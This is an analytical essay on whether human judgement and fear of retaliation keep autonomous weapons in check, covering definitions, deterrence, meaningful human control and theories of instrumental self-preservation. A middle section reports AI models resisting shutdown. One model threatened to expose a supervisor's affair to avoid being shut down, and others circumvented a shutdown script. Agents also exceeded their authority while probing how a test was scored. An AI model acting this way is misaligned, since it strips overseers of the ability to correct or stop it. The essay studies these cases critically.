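# Human control and deterrence as constraints on autonomous weapons

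## The argument that people and fear of retaliation keep autonomous weapons in check

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. In September 2026 states agreed on basic elements of a definition, and Outlook India reports that they will meet in Geneva in November to consider what should follow. The diplomacy stems from a worry that such weapons might kill people unintentionally or start a war nobody wanted. A common reassurance is that machines have no will of their own and no wish to survive, that people decide how to use force, and that people fear retaliation.

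The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines these weapons in much the same way. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how they work. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, weight or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a "target profile", a general description of what it should hit, such as the shape, infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. If the two match, the weapon strikes without a person choosing the specific target. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, ICRC adviser Neil Davison points out that the person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly who or what it will strike, or when and where.

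A weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to be autonomous. The ICRC's definition covers mines, close-in weapon systems (guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship) and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to dive into. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and according to the ICRC a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

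People often call systems autonomous weapons when they do not fit the definition. With a remotely piloted drone, a person chooses what it hits, however much software helps with the flying. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked this way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that operators largely flew the drone themselves and gave up control only in the final dive. A decision-support system fires nothing and only recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. The Israeli military describes its data-processing tools in these terms. By its account, which Outlook India summarises, the tools help analysts to cross-reference intelligence, while analysts identify the targets, officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. By contrast, Israel's Harpy drone is an autonomous weapon. Since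 the early 1990s, it has been able to detect a radar transmitter and destroy it with no operator involved.

Actual strikes can be hard to classify as human-controlled or autonomous. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. A New York Times investigation found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software had then selected a specific target, apparently the propane tanks. The finding is based on recovered wreckage and the judgement of Ukrainian officials and specialists. Russia has not confirmed it.

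### The four steps

The reassuring answer rarely appears whole. The version below is a reconstruction from writers and institutions that each defend a part of it.

1. A machine without self-awareness or a drive to preserve itself has no ends of its own, so it uses force only as people have arranged.
2. People exercise judgement over that use.
3. The people who command the weapons fear retaliation.
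4. So military AI stays in check for as long as machines remain like this.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun gave step 1 its clearest defence in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed to evolve the instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* draws the same contrast between real systems and the computers of science fiction. Prominent opponents of the step include the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes him as saying of chatbots in a shutdown test, "They want to survive like we do."

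Alex Hollings, a Marine veteran, applies step 1 to weapons in Sandboxx's *Why today's military AI isn't capable of 'going rogue'*. He imagines a robot arm that is meant to sort red marbles out of a bucket but also picks up a few blue ones. This would mean that someone had made a mistake with the sensor or the code, not that the arm had rebelled. Hollings considers a drone that destroys a friendly missile site along with the enemy ones to be the same kind of failure, with worse results.

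The marbles also show that step 1 is a weak claim. "As people have arranged" includes bad arrangements. Hollings accepts that an armed system could kill in ways its operator never intended, and he blames programming and testing. Step 1 therefore applies as well to a mine, which also has no ends of its own, and it implies only that every strike has a human cause, which is much weaker than a human intention.

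The defenders of step 1 do not go on to step 4. Zador and LeCun think people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and they can imagine a third world war between armies of robots. They write that even in the worst case, "the robots will remain under our command", and that we would have only ourselves to blame. Hollings ends by warning about AI that works exactly as intended but is used by people who mean harm. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a founder of the campaign for a ban, also agrees that these weapons are not self-aware robots plotting a takeover, but in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* he still calls them extremely dangerous. The disagreement over step 4 is mostly about steps 2 and 3.

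### Human judgement

Several governments have adopted some form of step 2 as policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that the relevant weapons must remain under human control. States have argued for years over how much control is enough. The policies also leave a more basic problem unsolved, because people may not exercise the judgement a design allows, and the argument depends on their doing so.

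A Pentagon official came close to asserting this in June 2026, saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The Bloomberg report quoting the official, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also describes a US targeting doctrine revised in April. The doctrine describes possible systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and leaves open the possibility that the speed of future warfare may require complete autonomy. The directive may also change. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an update, and asks what will protect soldiers and allies if the new text curtails human judgement. Step 2 therefore describes a practice that governments can change, and at least one is considering changing it.

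The "loop" in the official's statement is the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking it. Military writers distinguish three positions that a person can have:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets by itself, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call.
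- **On the loop:** the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. A close-in gun under supervision belongs here. Heller (2023) quotes the American directive's wording for weapons of this type, which operators can override but which need no further input to select and engage targets. The directive counts them as autonomous.
- **Out of the loop:** after activation a person can neither approve nor stop the attack. Ukrainian intelligence attributes this ability to the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that reportedly finds and attacks targets even where jamming has cut the radio link.

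These describe how a weapon is used as much as its hardware. Anduril has marketed the Altius as a drone with an operator *on* the loop, but its users reportedly keep the operator *in* the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on what it can do and partly on whether people let it do so. That supports step 2, since people can restrict a capable machine by policy alone, but they can also lift the restriction without any new engineering.

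In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his time leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for keeping a person in the loop. "AI computes; it does not judge", he writes. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that a soldier reads intent and context while software compares patterns of pixels. He limits the claim to close combat on the ground and grants that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude.

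Ramos acknowledges that his own evidence both supports and weakens his argument. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement, and he authorised his men to engage. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. The episode supports a modest form of step 2, in which a person can weigh the context and answer for the result, as Ramos immediately did to his commander, but will not necessarily be right.

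### Fear of retaliation

Step 3 depends on deterrence, which means persuading an opponent that the harm or risk from an act would outweigh the gain. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with losses greater than the gain, as when a state promises to answer a missile strike with strikes of its own. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, so it doesn't require a threat of retaliation. For example, a ship can deter missile attacks by carrying guns that can shoot down incoming missiles.

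Step 3 relies on deterrence by punishment, since retaliation is a form of punishment. Autonomous weapons can serve either kind of deterrence. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a naval blockade made up of weapons set to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a fixed distance. He expects the blockade to deter most consistently when the weapons perform predictably and the approaching side knows they do.

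That last condition concerns credibility, meaning how likely the other side thinks the defender is to carry out a threat. States go to some expense to raise it. In 1961 the United States sent an army brigade to West Berlin to deter a Soviet invasion. Theorists have compared such a force to a pane of glass that an invader has to break. Any attack on the city would have meant fighting American soldiers, which made an American response easier to believe.

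Wars can also escalate without anyone choosing a larger one, and step 3 is weak for different reasons when the escalation is accidental and when it is inadvertent. Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction. In a fictional example set in 2040, from Sharkey's article in Scientific American, a sensor fault causes an autonomous tank on Russia's border to shoot down an airliner, and NATO's autonomous weapons begin responding in under ten seconds. The threat of retaliation could not have deterred the first shot, because nobody decided to fire it. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that proves more provocative than the side taking it expected. Sacks sees a risk of this in Chinese military writing that recommends a limited use of force as a warning. The other side may mistake the warning for the start of an attack. Fear of retaliation can influence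 a leader's decision in this case, but the leader has misjudged what will provoke it.

### Two safeguards that both work through people

Human judgement and fear of retaliation protect against different failures. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre when the computer reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He reported a false alarm, though he could not be certain it was one. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile engines. Sharkey says that an autonomous system with the same inputs would have fired. This is a guess, since nobody built such a system, and Petrov was monitoring a warning system, which is closer to decision support than to a weapon. The case does show that an American threat to retaliate could not have corrected the error. Such a threat deters leaders who believe they can still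 avoid an attack, but a Soviet leader who trusted the alarm would have believed that one was already under way.

If a leader wants to attack a neighbour and the officers carry out every order, requiring an operator to approve each strike does not restrain the attack. The leader may still be deterred by the expectation that the neighbour or its allies will retaliate. The brigade in West Berlin was meant to deter the people who could order an invasion, and this did not depend on whether a Soviet tank crew would have hesitated.

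Since the safeguards are separate, a state can strengthen one at the expense of the other. Sacks observes that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation can signal resolve, because humans no longer decide whether to respond if the enemy crosses a set line. The threat becomes more believable because no operator will be able to reconsider it.

Both safeguards nonetheless depend on the judgement of operators and the fear of leaders, and the argument's own first step is that the weapon has neither. They affect the weapon only through people's decisions about whether to activate it, what target profile to give it, how large an area and how many hours to allow it, and whether to keep a working means of calling it off. People make most of these decisions before the strike. The ICRC therefore concludes that commanders, who cannot know the particular target, must assess in advance the lawfulness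 of every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and period in which it is active. Deterrence also has to work in advance. The prospect of retaliation can persuade a leader not to launch, but once the weapon is operating without human control, a leader who becomes frightened cannot stop it.

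## What follows when a weapon has no self-awareness or fear of destruction

Step 1 is about machines that lack self-awareness and a drive to preserve themselves. Those terms can refer to at least four properties, and a machine may have one without the others.

Conscious self-awareness means having experiences and being aware of oneself as the one who has them. A working model of oneself is much less demanding. It is information about its own state that a system uses to choose what to do next, as when a robot vacuum cleaner tracks its battery charge and returns to its dock. A felt drive to survive is a fear of destruction or a wish to go on existing, like the survival instinct of animals. Instrumental self-preservation is behaviour that keeps a system running because it cannot otherwise finish its task, without any fear or wish to live.

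A drone that recognises targets and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, differ a good deal on these properties.

| Property | Target-recognition drone | Language models | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious self-awareness | No sign of it | Some people claim it, without agreement | Researchers have no agreed test |
| Working model of itself | A thin one, covering things like position and battery charge | Some people claim a richer one | Predictions of its own performance that are better than an outsider's |
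| Felt drive to survive | No sign of it | Some people claim it, including Geoffrey Hinton | Resistance to shutdown even when shutdown would not affect the task |
| Instrumental self-preservation | None, unless its software plans around threats to the mission | Some models behave this way in tests | Resistance that appears when shutdown would interrupt the task and otherwise disappears |

A drone clearly has no self-awareness or fear of destruction. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller quotes a sample of the matching rule in such a weapon, which fires only when the probability of a match is above 95%. The rule does not mention the drone itself, and a loitering munition destroys itself when it hits its target. Other software may fly a drone home when the battery runs low, but an engineer wrote that behaviour in advance.

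It is harder to tell whether language models are self-aware or fear destruction. Hinton's remark that chatbots want to survive implies that they feel a drive to do so, and models that play national leaders in simulated crises write what look like assessments of their own abilities. But developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by people who fear death, so a model could write convincingly about wanting to live whether or not it wanted anything. Its behaviour in controlled tests is better evidence, and the main theory of what to look for predates language models.

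### Self-protection without fear

At a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, the roboticist Ronald Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of his listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro responded in his own talk that, unfortunately, even chess robots could do harm. He later posted the talk on his website as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009).

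Omohundro's reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) does not involve emotions. Suppose that a robot's only goal is to win chess games, and that it always picks the action with the most expected wins. To use invented numbers, it expects 1,000 more wins if it stays on and none if someone unplugs it. If the chance of being unplugged is one in ten, doing nothing gives it 900 expected wins. Hiding the plug would remove that risk but use up time in which it could have won 20 games, leaving 980, so the robot hides the plug. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) extends this reasoning. If the robot predicts that its owner will keep trying to unplug it, killing the owner also scores well, because its goal includes no penalty for murder.

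Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", which his abstract defines as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He was describing default behavior, not animal instincts, and he thought careful design could prevent it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that the argument made adults at some of his lectures stand up, red in the face, and scream, while his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily.

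The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the idea under the name "instrumental convergence", meaning that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, including staying active. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that staying active is useful because most goals require a working system to pursue them, not because life is desirable in itself.

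Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, proved a formal version in 2024, which Thorstad sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). An agent knows about a button that shuts it down. If it leaves the button alone, someone may press it. The agent can try to prevent this, which makes a press less likely, or press the button itself, which makes a press more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), that it plans by working backwards from its later choices, and that it cares about interfering with the button only because of what the interference leads to. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably try to cause one.

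The theorem therefore predicts both self-protection and self-destruction, depending on which helps to complete the task. A loitering munition that planned this way would avoid being shot down on its way to a target and then blow itself up. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives other exceptions to self-protection, such as a system that destroys itself so that a more capable one with the same goal can take over.

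### How far the argument reaches

Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals, and staying on could help with one but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. We cannot conclude that the agent will protect itself unless we know its goals and their relative weights. In a related objection discussed in *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that randomly chosen basic desires bias an agent towards certain choices but do not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* concedes that without knowing how strong the bias is, we can identify an incentive for self-preservation but cannot predict that the agent will act on it. Bostrom was also cautious. He thought that agents that do not value survival for its own sake would still care about it "instrumentally to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions.

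Thorstad also questions how Thornley gets from preferences to resistance. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than not, but drops it when asked. An artificial agent might likewise prefer to keep working in general and prefer to stop once told to. Thornley's assumption about the button rules out some agents of this kind, since they would care about more than the outcome.

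A more practical objection is that many systems don't plan in the required way. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the criticism that Omohundro's drives do not apply to every design, and that the simplest solution is to avoid building autonomous systems with animal-like goals. Chess programs are good evidence that the drives are not universal. They beat the best human players, but none has ever resisted being switched off, because they search only through board positions, which don't include the power switch.

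Instrumental self-preservation therefore doesn't require consciousness, but it does require at least a basic model of oneself that includes the possibility of being shut down, and the ability to plan around that possibility. The target-recognition drone can't plan in this way, so step 1 holds for weapons of that type. A system that managed a whole mission might be different. Suppose commanders tell it to keep an enemy's radars out of action for twelve hours, then try to recall it after three. The recall would leave the task unfinished, so unless the designers had made obeying a recall more important than the task, a capable planner would have a reason to avoid receiving the order. The weapon would then be working against its commanders' wishes, although it had no fear and no goal except the one they gave it.

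### What happens when researchers try to shut models down

Thorstad reviews two of the best-known tests on language models. In one, from 2025, researchers gave Claude 4, a model made by Anthropic, access to fictional emails. The emails implied that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

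Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen leading models on a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a message that the next use of the command would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

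The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

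In a follow-up test of three leading models, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining how the models should shut themselves down. Telling the models that they were being shut down so engineers could wipe them and replace them with a more capable system also worked. If the models had feared ending, this news should have made them resist more. The result fits much better with a model that is trying to finish its task and is unsure which instruction takes priority. It does not settle whether the models feel anything, since training can also teach a model to obey.

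Thorstad warns against drawing strong conclusions about catastrophes from these tests. No model in Schlatter's study could cause significant harm, the study used a single task, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown. All three models that resisted also date from 2025. But according to step 1, machines do only what people have arranged because they lack a survival drive. Even one capable model that keeps working after a plain instruction to allow shutdown is a problem for that claim.

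Systems can also exceed their instructions without any wish to survive, when nobody is trying to shut them down. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the OpenAI agents that exceeded their authority in July seemed motivated mainly by learning how their test was scored.

A weapon does not need self-awareness or a fear of destruction to kill people. The Mark 46 torpedo, which navies have used since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine in range after a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War sat in deep water, compared acoustic signatures and released a torpedo at any submarine that sounded Soviet. Heller uses both to show that people have long accepted weapons whose users do not choose the particular target. If a friendly submarine had sounded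 Soviet to a CAPTOR mine, the mine would have attacked it despite having no survival instinct.

### The case that fearlessness makes a weapon safer

Step 1 needs only that a machine has no ends of its own. Arkin makes the stronger claim that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which Heller quotes, he argues that designers can leave out the "emotions that cloud their judgment" and the anger and frustration that soldiers feel in battle. A robot would not panic or take revenge for a dead friend. It would also have less reason to shoot first. A soldier who waits to be sure that someone is hostile may be killed. Sauer's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016) summarises the argument that a machine could delay returning fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation.

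Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, objected to letting autonomous weapons take lives, but agreed that they typically would not act out of "revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear".

Heller collects evidence that fear causes wrongful shots. In one study, high anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20% to 40%. In another, active-duty infantry on a realistic shoot-or-don't-shoot course fired at more targets under high stress, whether friend or foe. The researchers attributed this to a desire for self-preservation. A third study showed police officers suspects who either had a gun or were trying to surrender. When the officers were highly anxious, their rate of wrong responses almost doubled, to nearly 20%, which Heller's source takes to mean that they shot about one surrendering suspect in five. Angry American soldiers were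 also more likely to hit or kick non-combatants and to damage property unnecessarily.

Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and always acts on reason. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and overloaded. In a US Army study of 2,000 soldiers in simulated combat, a quarter fell short of the lowest marksmanship grade, which requires hitting 23 of 40 targets. Armies have tried to train people out of their biases, but Heller finds little evidence that this works in combat.

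I think the criticism succeeds against anyone who assumes that human control guarantees care. But Heller's comparison has a similar weakness, because the studies tested only people. For machines, he relies on expected improvements in sensors and AI, and says it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. Sauer doubts that programmers will be able to write software in the foreseeable future for the necessary judgements, such as weighing the risk to civilians against a military advantage. If they can't, he says, the hope of more humane war is misguided.

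### A car at a checkpoint

Consider a hypothetical checkpoint at dusk. A car with four people in it comes down the road and does not slow down. It might carry a bomb, or its brakes might have failed. Let *p* be the probability of a bomb, *A* the loss if there is a bomb and nobody fires, and *B* the loss if there is no bomb and someone fires. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

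If we count losses in lives, excluding those of actual bombers, *B* is 4 for a car with four people in it. A soldier who stands there alone and values everyone equally has an *A* of 1, so he should fire only if he is more than 80% sure of a bomb. But he is frightened, and if he values his own life as much as ten strangers' lives, *A* rises to 10 and the threshold drops to about 29%. Fear may also distort his estimate of *p*. A calm observer might put the chance of a bomb at 10%, but the soldier, with a few seconds to decide, puts it at 40%, so he fires and kills a family.

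If a gun that nobody needs to protect replaces him, *A* is close to zero, the threshold is close to 100%, and the gun can wait until the car hits the barrier. If the car does contain a bomb, the army loses only a gun. Arkin's case is strongest here. It weakens if five soldiers are sleeping behind the barrier, because *A* is then 5 and the threshold is about 44%, however expendable the gun is. The gun still has the advantage that panic does not affect its estimate of the probability.

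An army might well give the gun a simpler rule than this calculation, such as to fire at any vehicle that crosses a painted line at more than 40 kilometres an hour. The car with failed brakes crosses the line at 60, and the gun kills the family without fear, anger or any interest in its own survival. A soldier might have noticed the driver waving or the children in the back. If every checkpoint in the country uses the same gun and rule, every family whose brakes fail is in danger, whereas some soldiers would have held their fire.

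Heller would reply that the people who write such rules and those who activate the weapons should make better decisions than a soldier under stress, because they are away from the noise and danger and have time to think. They do have more time, but they must decide without seeing the car. Whether that is worse than deciding under stress probably depends on how varied the traffic is. A rule for an empty road through a minefield is much easier to get right than one for a road to a market.

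### Fighting to the last machine

Fear also limits wars by making soldiers stop fighting. In *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, Antonio Salinas (2024) argues from 25 years in the US Marine Corps and Army that human attacks usually stall or break down long before the attackers run out of the means to continue. Soldiers freeze, stop to evacuate the wounded, retreat or surrender. Defenders who hold out to the last man are so rare that people still tell stories about Thermopylae and the Alamo. Salinas expects autonomous units to keep advancing past the burning wrecks of other machines, and expects defending "to the last machine" to become normal.

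He is making a prediction, since no army has fought this way. He also notes that the machines would advance only as long as they were programmed to, so designers could include a limit, such as having a unit withdraw once it has lost a third of its machines. Human units break without anyone having planned it, often against their commanders' wishes, but a programmed limit is optional, and a commander who wants to win whatever the losses can leave it out. Where machines fight only other machines, the extra losses may be mostly equipment. Persistence becomes more dangerous when people live near the fighting or make up the other side. Salinas also raises the possibility that governments will use force less cautiously when their own soldiers are not at risk.

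In a letter in the Arms Control Association's *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (2019), technology entrepreneur Jonathan Rodriguez writes that an AI system with the authority to escalate might, unlike a human commander, have nothing to lose. If it did not care about being destroyed, it could bluff carelessly and escalate on the chance that the other side would back down. Rodriguez recalls that Stanislav Petrov, who reported the false alarm in 1983, was a father of two, and suggests that a wish not to take part in annihilating humanity may have influenced him.

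Rodriguez thinks that giving the machine a survival instinct, the obvious remedy, could be even worse. The system might kill anyone who tried to switch it off, including its own country's leaders, or threaten nuclear retaliation to prevent a shutdown. These scenarios are speculative, and he offers no evidence that anyone could build such an instinct or has tried. They do show that "nothing to lose" is ambiguous. Human leaders are usually cautious because they could lose cities, an army, power or family as well as their own lives. A machine's objective could include losses to the population without including the machine's survival. Whether the machine was reckless would then depend on how well its designers had specified those losses. Rodriguez's machine is reckless because its objective leaves them out.

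### Who can refuse an order

In 2011 crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square demanded the removal of President Hosni Mubarak. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, argues in a Guardian column (2026) that Mubarak was certain to fall once the army made clear it would not fire on the crowds. Killer robots "would have had no such qualms", he writes, and Mubarak might have stayed in power if he had had them. Roth complains that the report governments agreed in Geneva in September covers only war, not repression. Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use autonomous weapons too.

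Human Rights Watch has made the underlying argument for years. Its *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012) warned that the weapons would lack human qualities that provide legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians. Fortune (2016) reported the organisation's point that people carry the burden of their decisions, which can curb orders to kill. Salinas adds that American soldiers know they do not have to follow unlawful orders, while a machine will kill whatever it is programmed to kill, which would make it attractive to dictators and people planning genocide.

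Heller thinks this idealises soldiers again. They can refuse unlawful orders, but he considers it much more common for them to obey. He cites a project that lists twenty conflicts in which armed groups or states deliberately kill more than 1,000 civilians a year. In a study of sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets, 59% were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Compassion also cannot prevent mistakes, and Heller quotes an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

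Soldiers' reluctance to kill can also change. In *수학적 살인* ("Mathematical Killing"), the Korean columnist Lee Dae-geun cites interviews by the military historian Samuel Marshall, who found that 75% to 80% of soldiers in the Second World War did not fire aimed shots. Historians have disputed his figures. By the Vietnam War, 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat, according to statistics that Heller quotes. He attributes such high rates to training and the instinct for self-preservation.

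Sometimes a soldier's mercy also endangers his own side. At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring day, unaware that he was exposed. They scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the man's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. The philosopher Michael Walzer cites the decision as admirable, while Heller thinks the sergeant had a point.

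Heller also replies that a machine could be built to refuse orders. Some roboticists believe they can program basic rules of the laws of war into a weapon so that an operator cannot override them. In Arkin's design, the weapon stores these rules in long-term memory, and two people must agree to change them ("two-key" permission). A weapon like this would not attack anyone it had classified as a civilian, even on a direct order.

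Such safeguards could stop a rogue lieutenant. They would do much less against a president who appoints both key holders, or whose engineers write a target profile that fits protesters. Heller and Roth also address different questions. Heller asks how often individual soldiers refuse orders, which may well be rarely, while Roth's example is about how many people a ruler needs. We can infer little about individual soldiers' compassion from the Egyptian army's decision, and its generals may have had political reasons for it, but Mubarak still could not do without them. Even if soldiers refuse unlawful orders only occasionally, a ruler who depends on thousands of them has more reason to worry about refusal than one who depends on a few technicians.

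People can still refuse at an earlier stage, by declining to build or supply the weapon. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and on 27 February the Pentagon rejected those limits. The Pentagon can look for another supplier, though, so this refusal constrains it less than the army's refusal constrained Mubarak, who had no other army.

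## What counts as human control of a weapon

In September 2026 Austria and Russia both told a UN meeting that people must control autonomous weapons. Austria wanted negotiations on a treaty, while Russia said each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Both statements appear in an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Two governments can agree on the word "control" and still disagree about whether people controlled a particular strike, so step 2 of the argument needs a more exact definition.

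The standard is usually called meaningful human control, which means control by someone with enough knowledge, time and power to decide an attack's outcome and answer for it. Nobody has settled how much is enough, but one can break control into five components and check a particular attack for each.

### The components of control

Knowledge means the person can say what the weapon will hit. Someone who cannot name the particular target should at least know what else in the area fits the target profile, and where the civilians are. Time means getting that information early enough to think about it. The power to stop an attack requires a working signal and a weapon that responds to it. Predictability means the person can forecast what the weapon will do where it will operate, including how often it will make mistakes. Responsibility means an identifiable person, who understood the weapon and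 could have decided otherwise, has to answer for the result.

One component of control may be of little use without the others. An off switch does not help a crew that has no time to use it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. If a sailor needs eight seconds to recognise it and decide, and the gun needs another four to hit it, the missile reaches the ship first.

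Predictability is also a weak form of control if the commander knows a weapon's error rates but not its surroundings. In an invented example, a loitering munition recognises 95% of military lorries and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for military ones. If 10 military and 1,000 civilian lorries used a road each day, it would identify about 9.5 military lorries and 10 civilian ones as military, so more than half of its identifications would be wrong. If only 20 civilian lorries used the road, about one identification in fifty would be wrong.

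Some components of control can make up for others. A person who cannot stop a weapon after launch may still control it if they know beforehand that nothing else in the area fits its target profile. This suggests testing any strike by finding the last moment when a person could have prevented it, then asking what that person knew at the time and whether they had long enough to consider it.

The table applies the components to four weapons.

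| | Landmine | Ship's automatic missile defence | Loitering munition searching an area | Drone locked on to a target its pilot chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The place, but not who will come | The sea and air around the ship | The area and the profile, but not the particular target | The particular target, as the camera shows it |
| Time | Ample before laying | Ample before switching on, then seconds per missile | Ample before launch, then very little | Usually seconds or minutes before the lock |
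| Power to stop | None, short of removing the mine | The crew can switch it off | Only while a radio link works | Only while a radio link works |
| Predictability | High for the fuse, low for the victim | High over open sea, lower near other aircraft | Depends on what else fits the profile | High, unless the software jumps to another object |
| Responsibility | Whoever ordered and laid it, if anyone can find out | The captain and crew | The commander who set the area, period and profile | The pilot and the commander |

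The landmine fails the test, although its mechanism is the simplest of the four. Its fuse reliably reacts to enough weight, but the last person who could have prevented the explosion may have left years earlier, knowing nothing about who would step on the mine. A timer that disables the mine after a few days would restore some control, because a soldier can better predict who will use a path this week than who will use it in ten years.

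A ship's crew has much more control over its gun because it stays with the weapon, sees the same patch of sea as the weapon and can turn the system off when a friendly aircraft approaches. The crew doesn't choose each target, so its control consists mainly in deciding when to have the system on. It would have less control over the same gun in a crowded strait.

Whether the loitering munition is under human control depends on what it searches for, where, and for how long. Its commander may know almost everything that matters if it searches for military radars over a strip of desert for twenty minutes, but if it searches for lorries near a town for six hours, the commander's information will be out of date long before the strike. The drone meets the test for human control most easily, and it isn't an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, because its pilot selected the target. The pilot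 can still lose control after the drone locks on to the target, for instance if jamming cuts the link and a child walks up to the vehicle before impact.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, starts from the relation between people and the whole system, whereas the components describe what a person has. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when those actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

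Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for human control. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. A tester can check this by changing a fact that ought to matter and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes too. Under the *tracing* condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must appreciate that others can rightly hold them responsible.

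A landmine fails the tracking condition because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, in war or in peace. It may pass the tracing condition, since an officer who orders a minefield can understand what mines do. An army can therefore have someone to blame for what a weapon does even if it did not control the weapon.

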